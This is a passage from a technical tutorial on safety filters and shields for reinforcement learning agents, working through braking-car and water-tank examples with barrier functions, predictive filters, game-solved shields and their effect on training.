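Smaller control-invariant sets also work. The states in which the car is at rest in front of the wall form one, because the car can stay at rest. The states with v² ≤ 6d form another, because braking at 3 m/s² is enough to stay in the set and the car can brake at 5 m/s². The states with d ≥ 5 and v ≤ 10 are not control-invariant, because a car 5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop and so must leave the set. A smaller set gives the car less freedom. At 20 metres from the wall, the rule v² ≤ 6d limits the car to 11 m/s,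 when 14 m/s would be safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the sets engineers can compute for complex systems may be far smaller than the largest possible one.

The largest set is usually computed by storing V at the points of a grid over the state space, which becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With 100 points per variable, the braking car needs 10,000 points and the steering car needs a million. A quadcopter has twelve variables, which describe its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, so it needs 10²⁴ points. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is meant to run in real time on the robot itself, but at 100 points per variable, even a thousandfold gain in speed allows only one and a half more variables. Bansal and colleagues review methods that split a large system into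 smaller ones and solve each separately, which works when the system has a suitable structure.

A neural network can approximate V without a grid, but it makes some errors. Nakamura and colleagues compared such a network with the grid solution for the steering car. The network wrongly classified 1.1 per cent of all states as safe, or about one in twenty of the unsafe states. Its policy kept the car out of the disc from 246 of 250 starting states in which the exact solution guaranteed safety. These results are good for a robot that would otherwise have no filter, but they don't guarantee safety. The researchers' main proposal applies the same equation to a latent space learned from camera images.

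### Switching to a backup policy

The simplest filter for continuous states either lets the learner's action through or replaces it with the action of a backup policy. Control engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm for it that needs a set C in which the backup policy always keeps the system:

1. Predict the next state under the learner's action.
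2. If that state is in C, let the action through.
3. Otherwise, apply the backup policy's action.

If the system starts in C, it stays there, because the filter lets the learner's action through only when the next state is in C, and the backup action is assumed to lead to a state in C. This argument depends on the model that predicts the next state but not on how the learner works, so engineers can retrain or replace the learner without verifying the filter again.

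For the rest of the comparison, the car starts 20 metres from the wall at 12 m/s, its brakes can produce 5 m/s², and the filter runs once a second. The learner selects coasting. After a second of coasting, the car would be 8 metres from the wall but would need 14.4 metres to stop, so the filter brakes at the full 5 m/s² instead. A second later, the car is 10.5 metres from the wall and moving at 7 m/s.

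When nobody can compute a suitable C, the filter can simulate the backup policy instead. It needs only a small set of states known to be safe, and it allows an action if the backup policy could then reach this set without failing. For a ground vehicle, this set may be the states in which it is at rest. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can fly in a safe circle, and a spacecraft can follow a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better in a changing environment, because the filter only has to update the simulation. The simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it predicts. It also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so a violation could in principle occur between two of them.

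A filter of this kind has saved at least one life. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fell unconscious in a turn of almost nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues recount that it fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take in this one recovery manoeuvre, and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain.

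Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told them that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. So they measured how late an alert pilot would pull up, by having pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they derived the rule that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground.

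Even when switching happens at the right time, the command can jump from no braking to full braking and back, which wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared a switching filter with one designed to change a human driver's actions as little as possible in motor racing. The second filter intervened significantly more smoothly and left drivers with more control.

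Designers also have to decide when the learner gets control back. The filter can return control as soon as the learner's action passes the test, or wait for a further condition, such as the car having stopped. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, lists requirements for safe switching that include rules for returning control and enough warning time to cover delays in the sensors and the switch.

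### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. It is a function h that is positive inside a control-invariant set and zero on the boundary, and the filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a rate that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross.

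For the car, h = d − v²/(2b) is suitable. The distance shrinks at rate v, and braking at u reduces the speed at rate u, so

ḣ = −v + vu/b = −v(1 − u/b).

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v).

At 20 metres and 12 m/s, h is 5.6. With α = 1 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 5 × (1 − 5.6/12), or about 2.67 m/s².

The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to the one the learner wanted:

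minimise (u − u_des)² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh and 0 ≤ u ≤ b,

where u_des is the learner's action. A learner that asks to coast gets 2.67, and one that asks to brake at 3 gets 3. With several actions and several barriers, this becomes a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly, as long as the system's rates of change depend linearly on the action. Hobbs and colleagues name two conditions for a guarantee. Obeying the constraint must keep the system in the set, and some available action must always obey it. The car meets the second because full braking makes ḣ zero, which is enough whenever h is not negative.

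The obvious barrier function, the distance to the wall h = d, does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the braking input u. The condition becomes v ≤ αd, which is either true or false at any given moment regardless of the braking, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues show that the problem remains even with unlimited braking. Higher-order barrier functions deal with it by also accounting for how the rate of change itself changes.

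The choice of α is a compromise. The filter requires the car to brake at 3.83 m/s² when α = 0.5, but at only 0.33 m/s² when α = 2. A low α makes the filter intervene early, sometimes unnecessarily. At 30 metres and 12 m/s, the car could coast for another second and still stop in time, but a filter with α = 0.5 already requires it to brake at 1.75 m/s². This breaks the principle of minimal interference, that a filter should change an action only when allowing it could lead to a violation.

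High values of α are risky if the filter updates too rarely, because the condition assumes continuous correction. Braking at 0.33 m/s² for one second leaves the car with 8.2 metres of room at 11.7 m/s, a speed from which it needs 13.6 metres to stop. With α = 1, the car stays safe even with one update per second, although h falls to 0.62 in that second, whereas continuous correction would have kept it above 2.

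### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans an escape before it lets the learner act. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_N that solves

minimise (u₀ − u_des)²,

on condition that every predicted state is acceptable and that the last one lies in a set known to be safe. It applies only u₀ and plans again at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it can carry out the rest of the old one, which remains valid as long as the model is right. The method comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead and replans at every step, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies it to autonomous and assisted racing.

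For the car, the filter looks for the gentlest braking in the first second that still leaves enough room to stop. After a second of braking at u, the speed is 12 − u and the distance is 20 − 12 + u/2 = 8 + u/2. The car can still stop if

(12 − u)²/10 ≤ 8 + u/2, or u² − 29u + 64 ≤ 0.

The smallest u that satisfies this is about 2.41 m/s², so a filter that decides once a second must brake at least that hard during the first second to guarantee that the car stops.

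How far ahead the filter must plan depends on which states the plan may end in. If the car must end at rest, a two-second plan is too short, because even full braking leaves it moving at 2 m/s, and the filter would find no plan for a state that is safe. A three-second plan is long enough. If the plan may end in any state with v² ≤ 2bd, one second is enough, but somebody has to compute that boundary first.

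A designer may want the filter to do more than prevent failure. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add a guarantee that the system also settles towards a desired path, and demonstrate it on a driver-assistance task.

### What each choice costs the car

The table follows the car until it stops, if the learner asks to coast at every step.

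| Filter | Braking in each second (m/s²) | Final distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, returns control as soon as possible | 5, 5, 0, 0, 5 | 1.6 m |
| Switching, brakes until the car has stopped | 5, 5, 5 | 5.6 m |
| Barrier function, α = 1 | 2.67, 4.67, 4.83 | 0.08 m |
| Predictive (smallest one-step correction) | 2.41, 5, 5 | 0 m |

The first filter alternates between full braking and none, and the second is steadier but stops the car well before it has to. The barrier function changes its command less abruptly than either switching filter with a release. The predictive filter interferes least in the first second, but this leaves the car exactly on the boundary, where it needs full braking all the way to the wall.

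A state on the boundary leaves no room for error. Suppose the brakes can produce only 4.8 m/s², although the filter assumes 5. Under the predictive filter, the car hits the wall at about 1.9 m/s, while under the barrier function it stops 6 centimetres short. That margin is more luck than design, and slightly weaker brakes would cause a crash there too. Planning with a lower b than the brakes are expected to deliver remedies both cases by moving the boundary away from the wall. Switching filters need the same precaution, since they too may let the learner drive up to the boundary.

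How often a filter checks the learner's actions can matter as much as the filter's type. At 12 m/s, the switching filter that checks once a second stops the learner from coasting once it is 26.4 metres from the wall. With ten checks a second, it could allow coasting until 15.6 metres. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares several filters in a similar way, by the set of states in which each does not intervene.

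Hobbs and colleagues simulated four filters on a system like this one, at ten decisions per second. The two switching filters, one using a precomputed set and the other a simulated backup policy, behaved almost identically. The two barrier filters also behaved almost identically to each other, but they intervened more gradually than the switching filters and were slightly more cautious. The filters differed more in what the designer had to supply. A precomputed set is hard to find for a complex system, while simulation requires a reliable backup policy and a safe place for it to end. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) presents these families as variants of a single framework. All of them can run while an agent is still learning. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects the agent.

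### Learning the correction from data

All of these filters need a model of the system. Dalal and colleagues learned one from data and used it to correct actions. Their model predicts only how a safety signal c, such as a temperature, will change in one step:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

A neural network computes g(s), the sensitivity of the signal to each part of the action a. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the smallest correction has a formula. If the signal must not exceed C, the corrected action is

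a* = a − λg(s), where λ = max{0, (c(s) + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s))}.

The numerator of λ is the amount by which the predicted signal exceeds its limit. Suppose a server room is at 28 °C with a limit of 30 °C, and each unit of extra workload warms it by 1.5 degrees per step. An agent that requests 2 units would bring the room to 31 °C. The excess is 1 degree, so λ is 1/2.25, and the correction reduces the request to about 1.33 units, which brings the room to 30 °C.

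Dalal and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and a network with ten hidden neurons was large enough. They tested it on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent had to keep a ball near a moving target by setting its velocity, and in the other two it had to steer a spaceship to a target by firing its thrusters. Over ten runs of each task, the corrected agent never broke a constraint. Agents that received a penalty near the walls broke constraints in a significant share of episodes with each of the six penalty zone widths they tried.

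During data collection, an episode of random actions ended when the agent crossed a limit, so some violations still occurred before training began. Dalal and colleagues compare this to industrial practice, in which a cautious backup controller takes over at a limit set well below the dangerous one. They also found that smaller prediction errors did not necessarily mean better protection. A model trained on episodes that each repeated one random action fitted its data better than a model trained on varied actions, but protected the agent less well.

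The method checks only one step ahead, and its formula assumes that no more than one constraint needs correcting at a time. For the braking car, one step can be too few. If the safety signal is the distance to the wall, coasting from 20 metres at 12 m/s passes the test, because the car will still be 8 metres away a second later. At the next decision, the car would have to brake at 8 m/s² to avoid hitting the wall within the next second, but its brakes can produce only 5 m/s², so it hits the wall at 8 m/s.

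Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by adding slack to the limits. In the spaceship's 1-unit-wide corridor, correction began 0.05 units from the walls, which was enough for a craft slowed by damping. For the car, slack would recreate the wide forbidden strip, which restricts slow cars as much as fast ones. Using d − v²/(2b) as the signal would avoid this, but it requires knowing how hard the car can brake, and the method was meant to learn such things from data.

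## How does a shield turn a rule into a set of allowed actions?

A shield does the same job as the filters in the braking example, but its designer starts from a rule in temporal logic and a coarse model. The model has a finite number of states, so a program can work out which actions are safe in each state before training begins. During training, the shield only has to look up the safe actions for the current state.

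### From factory supervisors to shields

The method comes from control theory. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control for systems that change through separate events, such as a factory machine that starts a job, finishes it, breaks down and returns to service. A supervisor observes these events and blocks some of them. It can stop the machine from starting a job, but not from breaking down. Their paper *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) showed that one can determine whether a suitable supervisor exists by finding the largest set of legal event sequences that a supervisor can enforce by blocking only the events it controls. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), names the separation of the system from its controller as the model's main advantage. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by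 Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), places shielding within this theory and treats the shield as a supervisor that disables some of the learner's actions.

The term "shield" comes from work on digital hardware, where a chip design can be too complex for anyone to prove that it always obeys its critical rules. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small circuit, the shield, that corrects its outputs. The shield must meet two requirements. The first is correctness, which means that the design and shield together always obey the rules, whatever the design does. The second is minimal interference, which means that the shield changes an output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could discard the design's outputs and always give the same safe one, losing everything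 useful about the design.

Their example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Let p = 1 if an emergency vehicle is approaching, and let h and f be 1 when the design gives green to the highway and the farm road. A shield for these two rules needs only two formulas for the corrected lights:

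h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f.

If the design gives both roads a green light and there is no emergency vehicle, the shield turns the farm road's light red and keeps the highway's green. It passes every permitted output through unchanged.

A third rule requires a step in which both lights are red before green passes from one road to the other. The shield now needs memory, and a correction can affect what it must do next. Suppose the farm road has green and the design then gives green to both roads. The shield could keep the farm road green or turn both lights red. If it keeps the farm road green and the design next gives green to the highway alone, the shield has to correct that output too. Turning both lights red avoids the second correction. Bloem and colleagues found such choices by solving a game against all possible future inputs and outputs. They also limited how long a shield may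 keep deviating from the design after a single violation.

This shield, like a filter for a physical agent, can't halt the system or delay an output until more information arrives. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents in 2017 and added a model of the environment. One of their examples, a hot-water tank, is small enough to work through completely.

### The rule and the model for a water tank

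The tank holds 100 litres. When its inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second whether the valve is open or closed. The energy a heater uses to keep the water warm depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn when to open and close the valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

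With one step per second, Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule as a formula with four parts:

G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The first two parts limit the level. The third requires a valve that is open at one step and closed at the next to stay closed for two more steps, making three seconds in all. The fourth applies the same requirement when the valve opens.

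An automaton for the last two parts has to record the valve's position and whether the valve has been in it for one second, two seconds, or at least three, which gives six valve conditions. For the first two parts, Alshiekh and colleagues use three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The two outer labels include levels that break the rule, so the shield has to treat both as failures. This removes one litre of usable space at each end of the tank.

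The model of the tank must represent the level more finely than these labels do, since 50 litres and 98 litres call for different precautions. The flow rates determine how the level changes. With the valve open, it rises by 0 to 2 litres per second, and it cannot fall because at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 flows out. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre per second. The model doesn't include probabilities for these changes or the heater.

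Combining the automaton with the model gives a game with 602 states, roughly one for each combination of six valve conditions and about a hundred one-litre levels. One of the states is an error state, which covers every run that has broken the rule. Another, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, covers every run in which the tank has done something the model excludes, such as gaining 5 litres in one second.

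### Solving the game

As in the reachability calculation with disturbances, the agent plays against an opponent, here the environment. At each step, the agent sets the valve and the environment chooses any flows the model allows. The agent wins if the run never reaches the error state.

The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, a program starts with W₀, which contains every state except the error state, and repeatedly removes losing states:

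Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some action keeps every possible next state in Wₖ}.

The procedure stops when a round removes no states. This must happen eventually, because the number of states is finite and every earlier round removes at least one. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the running time is proportional to the size of the game's graph. Corsi and colleagues use the same procedure on their grid cells. It is a yes-or-no version of the reachability calculation for the braking car, and W is the model's largest control-invariant set.

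For the tank, the first round removes states in which the valve cannot yet move and the tank could fail in the next second. If the valve has been open for only one or two seconds, it must stay open for at least one more, which can add 2 litres, so any level above 97 is losing. If the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds, any level below 2 is losing, because another litre may flow out.

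The second round finds states that can lead to these. If the valve has been open for one second and the level is above 95, the level can rise above 97 in the next second, when the valve still cannot close. If the valve has been closed for one second and the level is below 3, the level can fall below 2 in the next second, when the valve still cannot open. The third round removes nothing, because a valve that has held its position for three seconds can move, and at least one of its two settings is safe at every level from 1 to 99 litres. If levels are counted in whole litres, the procedure removes only 9 of the 594 combinations of valve condition and acceptable level.

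The shield can now list the allowed actions in each remaining state. An action is allowed if every state it can lead to under the model is in W.

| Valve condition | Shield allows "open" | Shield allows "close" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for three seconds or more | at 93 litres or below | at 2 litres or above |
| Open for three seconds or more | at 97 litres or below | at 4 litres or above |
| Closed for one or two seconds | never | always |
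| Open for one or two seconds | always | never |

The limit of 93 litres comes from the three-second rule. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nobody uses any water. The level can therefore reach 99 litres if the valve opens at 93, which is still acceptable, but opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100, which is not.

The agent must open a closed valve once the level is below 2 litres, because another second without inflow could take it below 1. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, since the inflow is at least as large as the outflow. But the agent may not close the valve again until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, in which the tank can lose 3 litres. The shield forbids closing the valve at 3 litres, even though this would do no harm if people drew no water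 in those three seconds, because the worse case is possible under the model.

Without the three-second rule, the agent could open the valve at any level up to 97 litres and close it at any level down to 2. That rule, which depends on history, tightens the limits to 93 and 4 litres.

### When no safe action exists

Sometimes the procedure removes every state, and then no shield can enforce the rule. This would happen with the same valve on a 7-litre tank. When the valve has been closed for three seconds and 1 litre remains, keeping it closed may leave the tank dry, but opening it commits the agent to an inflow that may bring the level to 7 litres. Removing this state makes others losing, because the environment can drain a closed tank to 1 litre, and the procedure continues until no states remain. A designer would have to fit a better valve, get tighter limits on the flow rates or relax the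 rule.

Each half of the rule is easy to obey by itself. An agent can avoid overflowing the 7-litre tank by never opening the valve, or avoid letting it run dry by never closing the valve. Two shields that each enforce one half perfectly can therefore leave the agent with no action that both allow.

Corsi and colleagues compute a separate shield for each rule and combine the shields while the robot is running, which can leave some states with no allowed actions. Their program first keeps only the actions that every relevant shield allows. It then removes states with no remaining actions and continues removing states in the usual way until nothing changes. The result is the same as computing one shield for all the rules from the start, but combining the shields was up to five times faster in their experiments.

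A new shield for a robot exploring an unknown area may also fail to cover the robot's current state. To prevent this, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe, so the current shield confines the robot to the area within that range. The robot keeps using this shield until a new one covers its current state.

Even checking that a safe action always exists is harder when states and actions are continuous, because a program cannot go through the states one by one. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this property realizability and proves that a program can verify it even for shields with memory, such as one that prevents a robot from going in a loop.

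### Before or after the learner

In one of the two placements Alshiekh and colleagues describe, a pre-shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from in the current state. With 95 litres in the tank and the valve closed, the list contains only "close". At 50 litres, if the valve has been in its current position for three seconds, the list contains both "open" and "close".

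A post-shield sits between the learner and the environment. The learner can choose any action, and the shield passes on safe choices and replaces unsafe ones. If the learner tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed.

Both shields use the same winning region, so they permit the same actions, but they make different demands on the learner. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of permitted actions, usually as a mask that marks each action as available or unavailable. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do this. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. (Corsi and colleagues use the two terms differently: for them, pre-shielding takes place during training and post-shielding during deployment.)

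The tank has only two actions, so when a post-shield rejects one, it substitutes the other. A robot with more actions may have several safe alternatives, and the basic construction picks one arbitrarily. To give the learner more influence, Alshiekh and colleagues let it submit a ranking of actions. Suppose a robot ranks its moves as north, east and west. If north leads into a wall and east would begin a third step in a row on a bomb, the shield chooses west. The ranking can omit actions, and if no ranked action is safe, the shield chooses a safe unranked one.

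Corsi and colleagues instead use the safe action closest to the one the learner chose. They note that this does not guarantee good long-term results, and they consider how to choose the best replacement an open problem.

### Why the shield is correct

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields meet both requirements from the hardware work. They assume that a Markov decision process can describe the environment and that the coarse model is sound, meaning that it permits everything the real environment does. The proof also requires that the shield receives the correct label at each step and that its action takes effect as intended. As Könighofer and colleagues note, a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

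If the run starts in the winning region, the proof of correctness has four steps:

1. Every state in W has at least one action that keeps all possible next states in W, since the procedure would otherwise have removed it. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty.
2. The shield lets only such actions through, so the next state is also in W.
3. The same reasoning applies at the next step, and at every step after that.
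4. The error state is not in W, so the run never reaches it and never breaks the rule.

Like the argument for switching filters, this proof holds for any learner, even one that always tries to make the tank overflow.

The proof guarantees that the rule holds only until the environment does something the model excludes. At that point the run enters the paradise state, which the game counts as a win because the agent cannot be expected to win against behaviour outside the model. Suppose a burst pipe adds 5 litres to the tank in one second, which the model excludes. The run enters the paradise state, and from then on the shield, taken literally, allows every action. A designer who wants protection in such a case has to add it separately, for example with a fallback that closes the valve and raises an alarm.

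### Why it interferes as little as possible

The proof of minimal interference shows that a shield could not safely allow any of the actions it blocks. The shield blocks an action only if it can lead to a state outside W. From there, the environment can force a violation using only moves the model permits, whatever the agent does. Because the rule is a safety specification, the violation occurs within finitely many steps.

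Alshiekh and colleagues then construct a second environment in which every move the model permits is equally likely. This environment fits the model and everything that has happened so far, so the shield cannot rule it out. The sequence of moves that leads to the violation is finite, and each move has a nonzero probability, so the whole sequence does too. Any shield that is safe in every environment that fits the model must therefore block the action.

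If the valve is closed at 3 litres in the second environment, which uses whole litres, the level either stays the same or falls by 1 litre each second, with equal probability. The tank runs dry within the three seconds if the level falls every time, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The real tank's outflow may never exceed half a litre per second. In that case, at least 1.5 litres remain after three seconds, and the shield's intervention is unnecessary. The intervention is minimal only relative to a model that allows an outflow of 1 litre per second.

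Corsi and colleagues state the same limitation for their grid-based shields. The worst-case approach can also be too strict because it treats a very unlikely event the same as a common one. Probabilistic shields avoid this by blocking an action only when its risk exceeds a chosen threshold, but they give a weaker guarantee.

For a given model and safety specification, each state has one most permissive list of allowed actions. If two sets of lists both guarantee safety, a shield can allow every action that either set allows in the current state, because each action still leads to a state from which the agent can remain safe. Liveness requirements, such as eventually reaching an exit, lack this property. A robot might be able to reach the exit through either of two corridors, but if it may switch between the two plans at every step, it can keep turning back and never arrive.

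### How large a shield is

The number of states in a shield is at most the number in the rule's automaton multiplied by the number in the model. If the valve had to stay in position for six seconds instead of three, the automaton would need twelve valve conditions, and the shield would have about 1,200 states. Tracking the level in half-litres would also double the shield's size.

Variables that the model can leave out do not increase this size. If the learner also receives the water temperature, in 50 steps, and the hour of the day, it has 1,200 times as many combinations to learn about (more than 700,000), but the shield still has 602 states. A program computed the tank's shield in less than a second and the simulated car's in two seconds.

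Some shields need no memory. If a rule only forbids certain conditions, its automaton has a single state apart from the error state, and the shield is no larger than the model. If the current label also determines the model's state, the allowed actions depend only on that label. This would be true of a tank without the three-second rule if its label gave the level to the nearest litre.

The number of states becomes a problem when a rule involves several parts that change independently. Ramadge and Wonham describe users who share a resource, each of whom is idle, requesting it or using it. Two users have 9 combined states, and ten have 59,049. Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts. Using separate shields helps if the parts don't affect each other. Two tanks with separate supplies need two shields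 of about 600 states each, whereas a rule about their combined inflow could require one shield with around 360,000.

Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but they expect some real applications to have far more.

### What current tools automate

Until recently, adding a shield to a learning program took considerable work. Tempest, a program that computes shields for environments with random outcomes, ran from the command line, and users had to convert its output into a form their own software could read. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces TempestPy, which provides the same functions in Python through Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments. The paper also introduces MiniGridSafe, which extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds. It adds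 slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other characters that can patrol, wander or follow the agent.

In MiniGridSafe, a user can add a shield in three steps:

1. A function called `write_prism()` produces a model of the grid world in PRISM, a language for describing systems with random outcomes. The user does not have to write or read the model.
2. A `ShieldFactory` takes this model and a safety property, and calculates the risk of every action in every state. The risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and afterwards behaves as safely as possible. The user chooses the highest acceptable risk, and the factory builds the shield.
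3. A `PreShieldWrapper` encloses the environment and gives the learner a mask of allowed actions at every step.

One of the demonstrations is similar to the water tank example. An agent has to reach a goal without being caught by another character, and the acceptable risk is set to zero. The other character follows a fixed patrol route, but the software treats it as an opponent that may make the worst possible move for the agent. The resulting shield allows only actions that leave the agent a guaranteed way to escape. This is more cautious than a fixed patrol requires, but it would also protect the agent from a character that hunted it.

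When every action in a state exceeds the acceptable risk, TempestPy's pre-shield allows those with the lowest risk. The learner therefore always has an available action, but the chosen level of safety no longer holds.

Outside MiniGridSafe, the user still has to write the PRISM model, which can take considerable effort and knowledge of the language, and supply a function that converts each observation into a state of the model. For the tank, this function would return the level and how long the valve had been in its current position. An error in this function can do as much damage as an error in the model. If it returned a level 2 litres too low, the shield would allow the agent to open the valve at 95 litres, and the tank could overflow.

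The software stores every state of the model individually, so it can only handle small state spaces. Its developers plan to use a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for other environments, including the robot simulator Isaac Lab.

A list covering thousands of states is also hard for a person to check. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to summarise a shield as decision trees, which show the actions it allows in a given situation and why it classifies the others as unsafe. In the experiments, these trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields they described. The four-row table for the water tank is a similar summary made by hand, and an engineer who knows the valve can check its limits of 93 and 4 litres without software.

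## What does being corrected do to the agent's learning?

When a filter replaces an action during training, the learner's next state and reward come from an action it did not choose. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, the learner chose to coast (action a), but the switching filter braked at 5 m/s² instead (action a′). The learner could store this step as the result of coasting, of braking, or of coasting with a penalty added. How it stores the step affects how well it learns and how it behaves if somebody later removes the filter.

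### Which action should the learner record?

If the learner stores a, its data will show that coasting towards a wall slows the car down, which is true only of the car with its filter. Coasting and full braking have the same result in this state, so the learner has no reason to prefer braking and may select coasting for ever, which does no harm while the filter is in place.

If the agent stores a′, the data accurately describe how the car behaves but contain nothing about coasting. Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state, would never update its estimate for coasting in this state. If that estimate started out higher than the value of braking, the agent will keep selecting coasting.

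The third option is to store the action a with the reward r + p, where p is negative. Coasting now has a lower value than braking, so the agent can learn to brake without ever hitting the wall. But the penalty also changes the task, and an agent that tries to avoid every correction may stay further from the boundary than it needs to.

Not every algorithm can use all three. Off-policy algorithms can learn from old data and from actions that some other policy chose, so a′ is as good a record as any. On-policy algorithms learn only from what their current policy has just done. They change the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

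A · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability (or, for continuous actions, the probability density) with which the policy chooses a in state s, and A measures how much better than expected things went afterwards. This is correct on average only if the policy itself drew a. Suppose the policy draws its braking from a normal distribution with mean 1 m/s² and standard deviation 0.5. The gradient with respect to the mean is (a − 1)/0.25, which is 2 for an action one standard deviation above the mean and 16 for the filter's 5 m/s². One correction therefore moves the policy eight times as far as an ordinary action, towards or away from braking depending on whether the next few steps happened to go well.

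Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, accordingly hold that an on-policy algorithm must store its own action, while an off-policy one may store either and treat the filter as an expert. They also make the penalty depend on the size of the correction:

r − α‖a − a′‖²,

where α is a weight. With α = 1, a learner that coasts when the filter brakes at 5 loses 25, and one that brakes at 4 loses only 1, so it can tell that it was nearly right.

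A learner can also update several actions at once. With the post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner assigns the real reward to the action the shield carries out, and either the same reward or a penalty to each action the shield rejected. Hamilton and colleagues describe, but did not test, a more ambitious scheme that stores both the real step and a model's estimate of what the rejected action would have done. With a pre-shield, the learner doesn't have to account for replaced actions, because the shield never replaces any.

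In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2023) surveyed and benchmarked the main ways of restricting a learner: masking unsafe actions, replacing them, and projecting them onto the nearest safe action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues cite the paper for its detailed comparison of what the learner should store, and among studies in which filtering during training reduced the experience the agent needed and occasionally improved the final policy.

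### Does learning still converge?

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they eventually find the best policy in any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield need not spoil this, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a shield state. If g(s, q, a) is the action that the shield passes on when the learner selects a, the next environment state is s′ with probability

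p(s′ | s, g(s, q, a)).

This depends only on the current pair and the learner's action, as the definition requires, and so do the reward and the next shield state. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges here too. The argument does not cover algorithms that lack a convergence proof for the ordinary case, which include most of those that use neural networks.

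It fails if the learner cannot observe the shield's state and that state matters. For example, a learner in the water tank with the three-second rule might observe the water level and the valve's position, but not how long the valve has been in that position. At 50 litres with the valve closed, selecting "open" sometimes opens the valve and sometimes does nothing, depending on how long the valve has been closed. The learner does not need this information if the shield needs no memory beyond the current state.

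It also fails if the shield changes how it chooses replacement actions. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the shield to choose at random among safe actions, but the probabilities for a given state and ranking have to stay constant. This condition can break if engineers recompute the shield as a robot discovers new obstacles, or if the filter is still learning.

Convergence is of little use if the best policy under the filter is much worse than the best safe policy. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a theorem by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues to give conditions under which the two are equally good. The filter must always keep the system out of the unsafe set, and it must leave alone every action that already does so. Every safe policy then passes through the filter unchanged. Whatever the learner proposes, the resulting behaviour is that of some safe policy, so the learner cannot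 get a higher return than the best safe policy. A more cautious filter excludes some safe policies, which may reduce the agent's reward.

### Early experiments with shields

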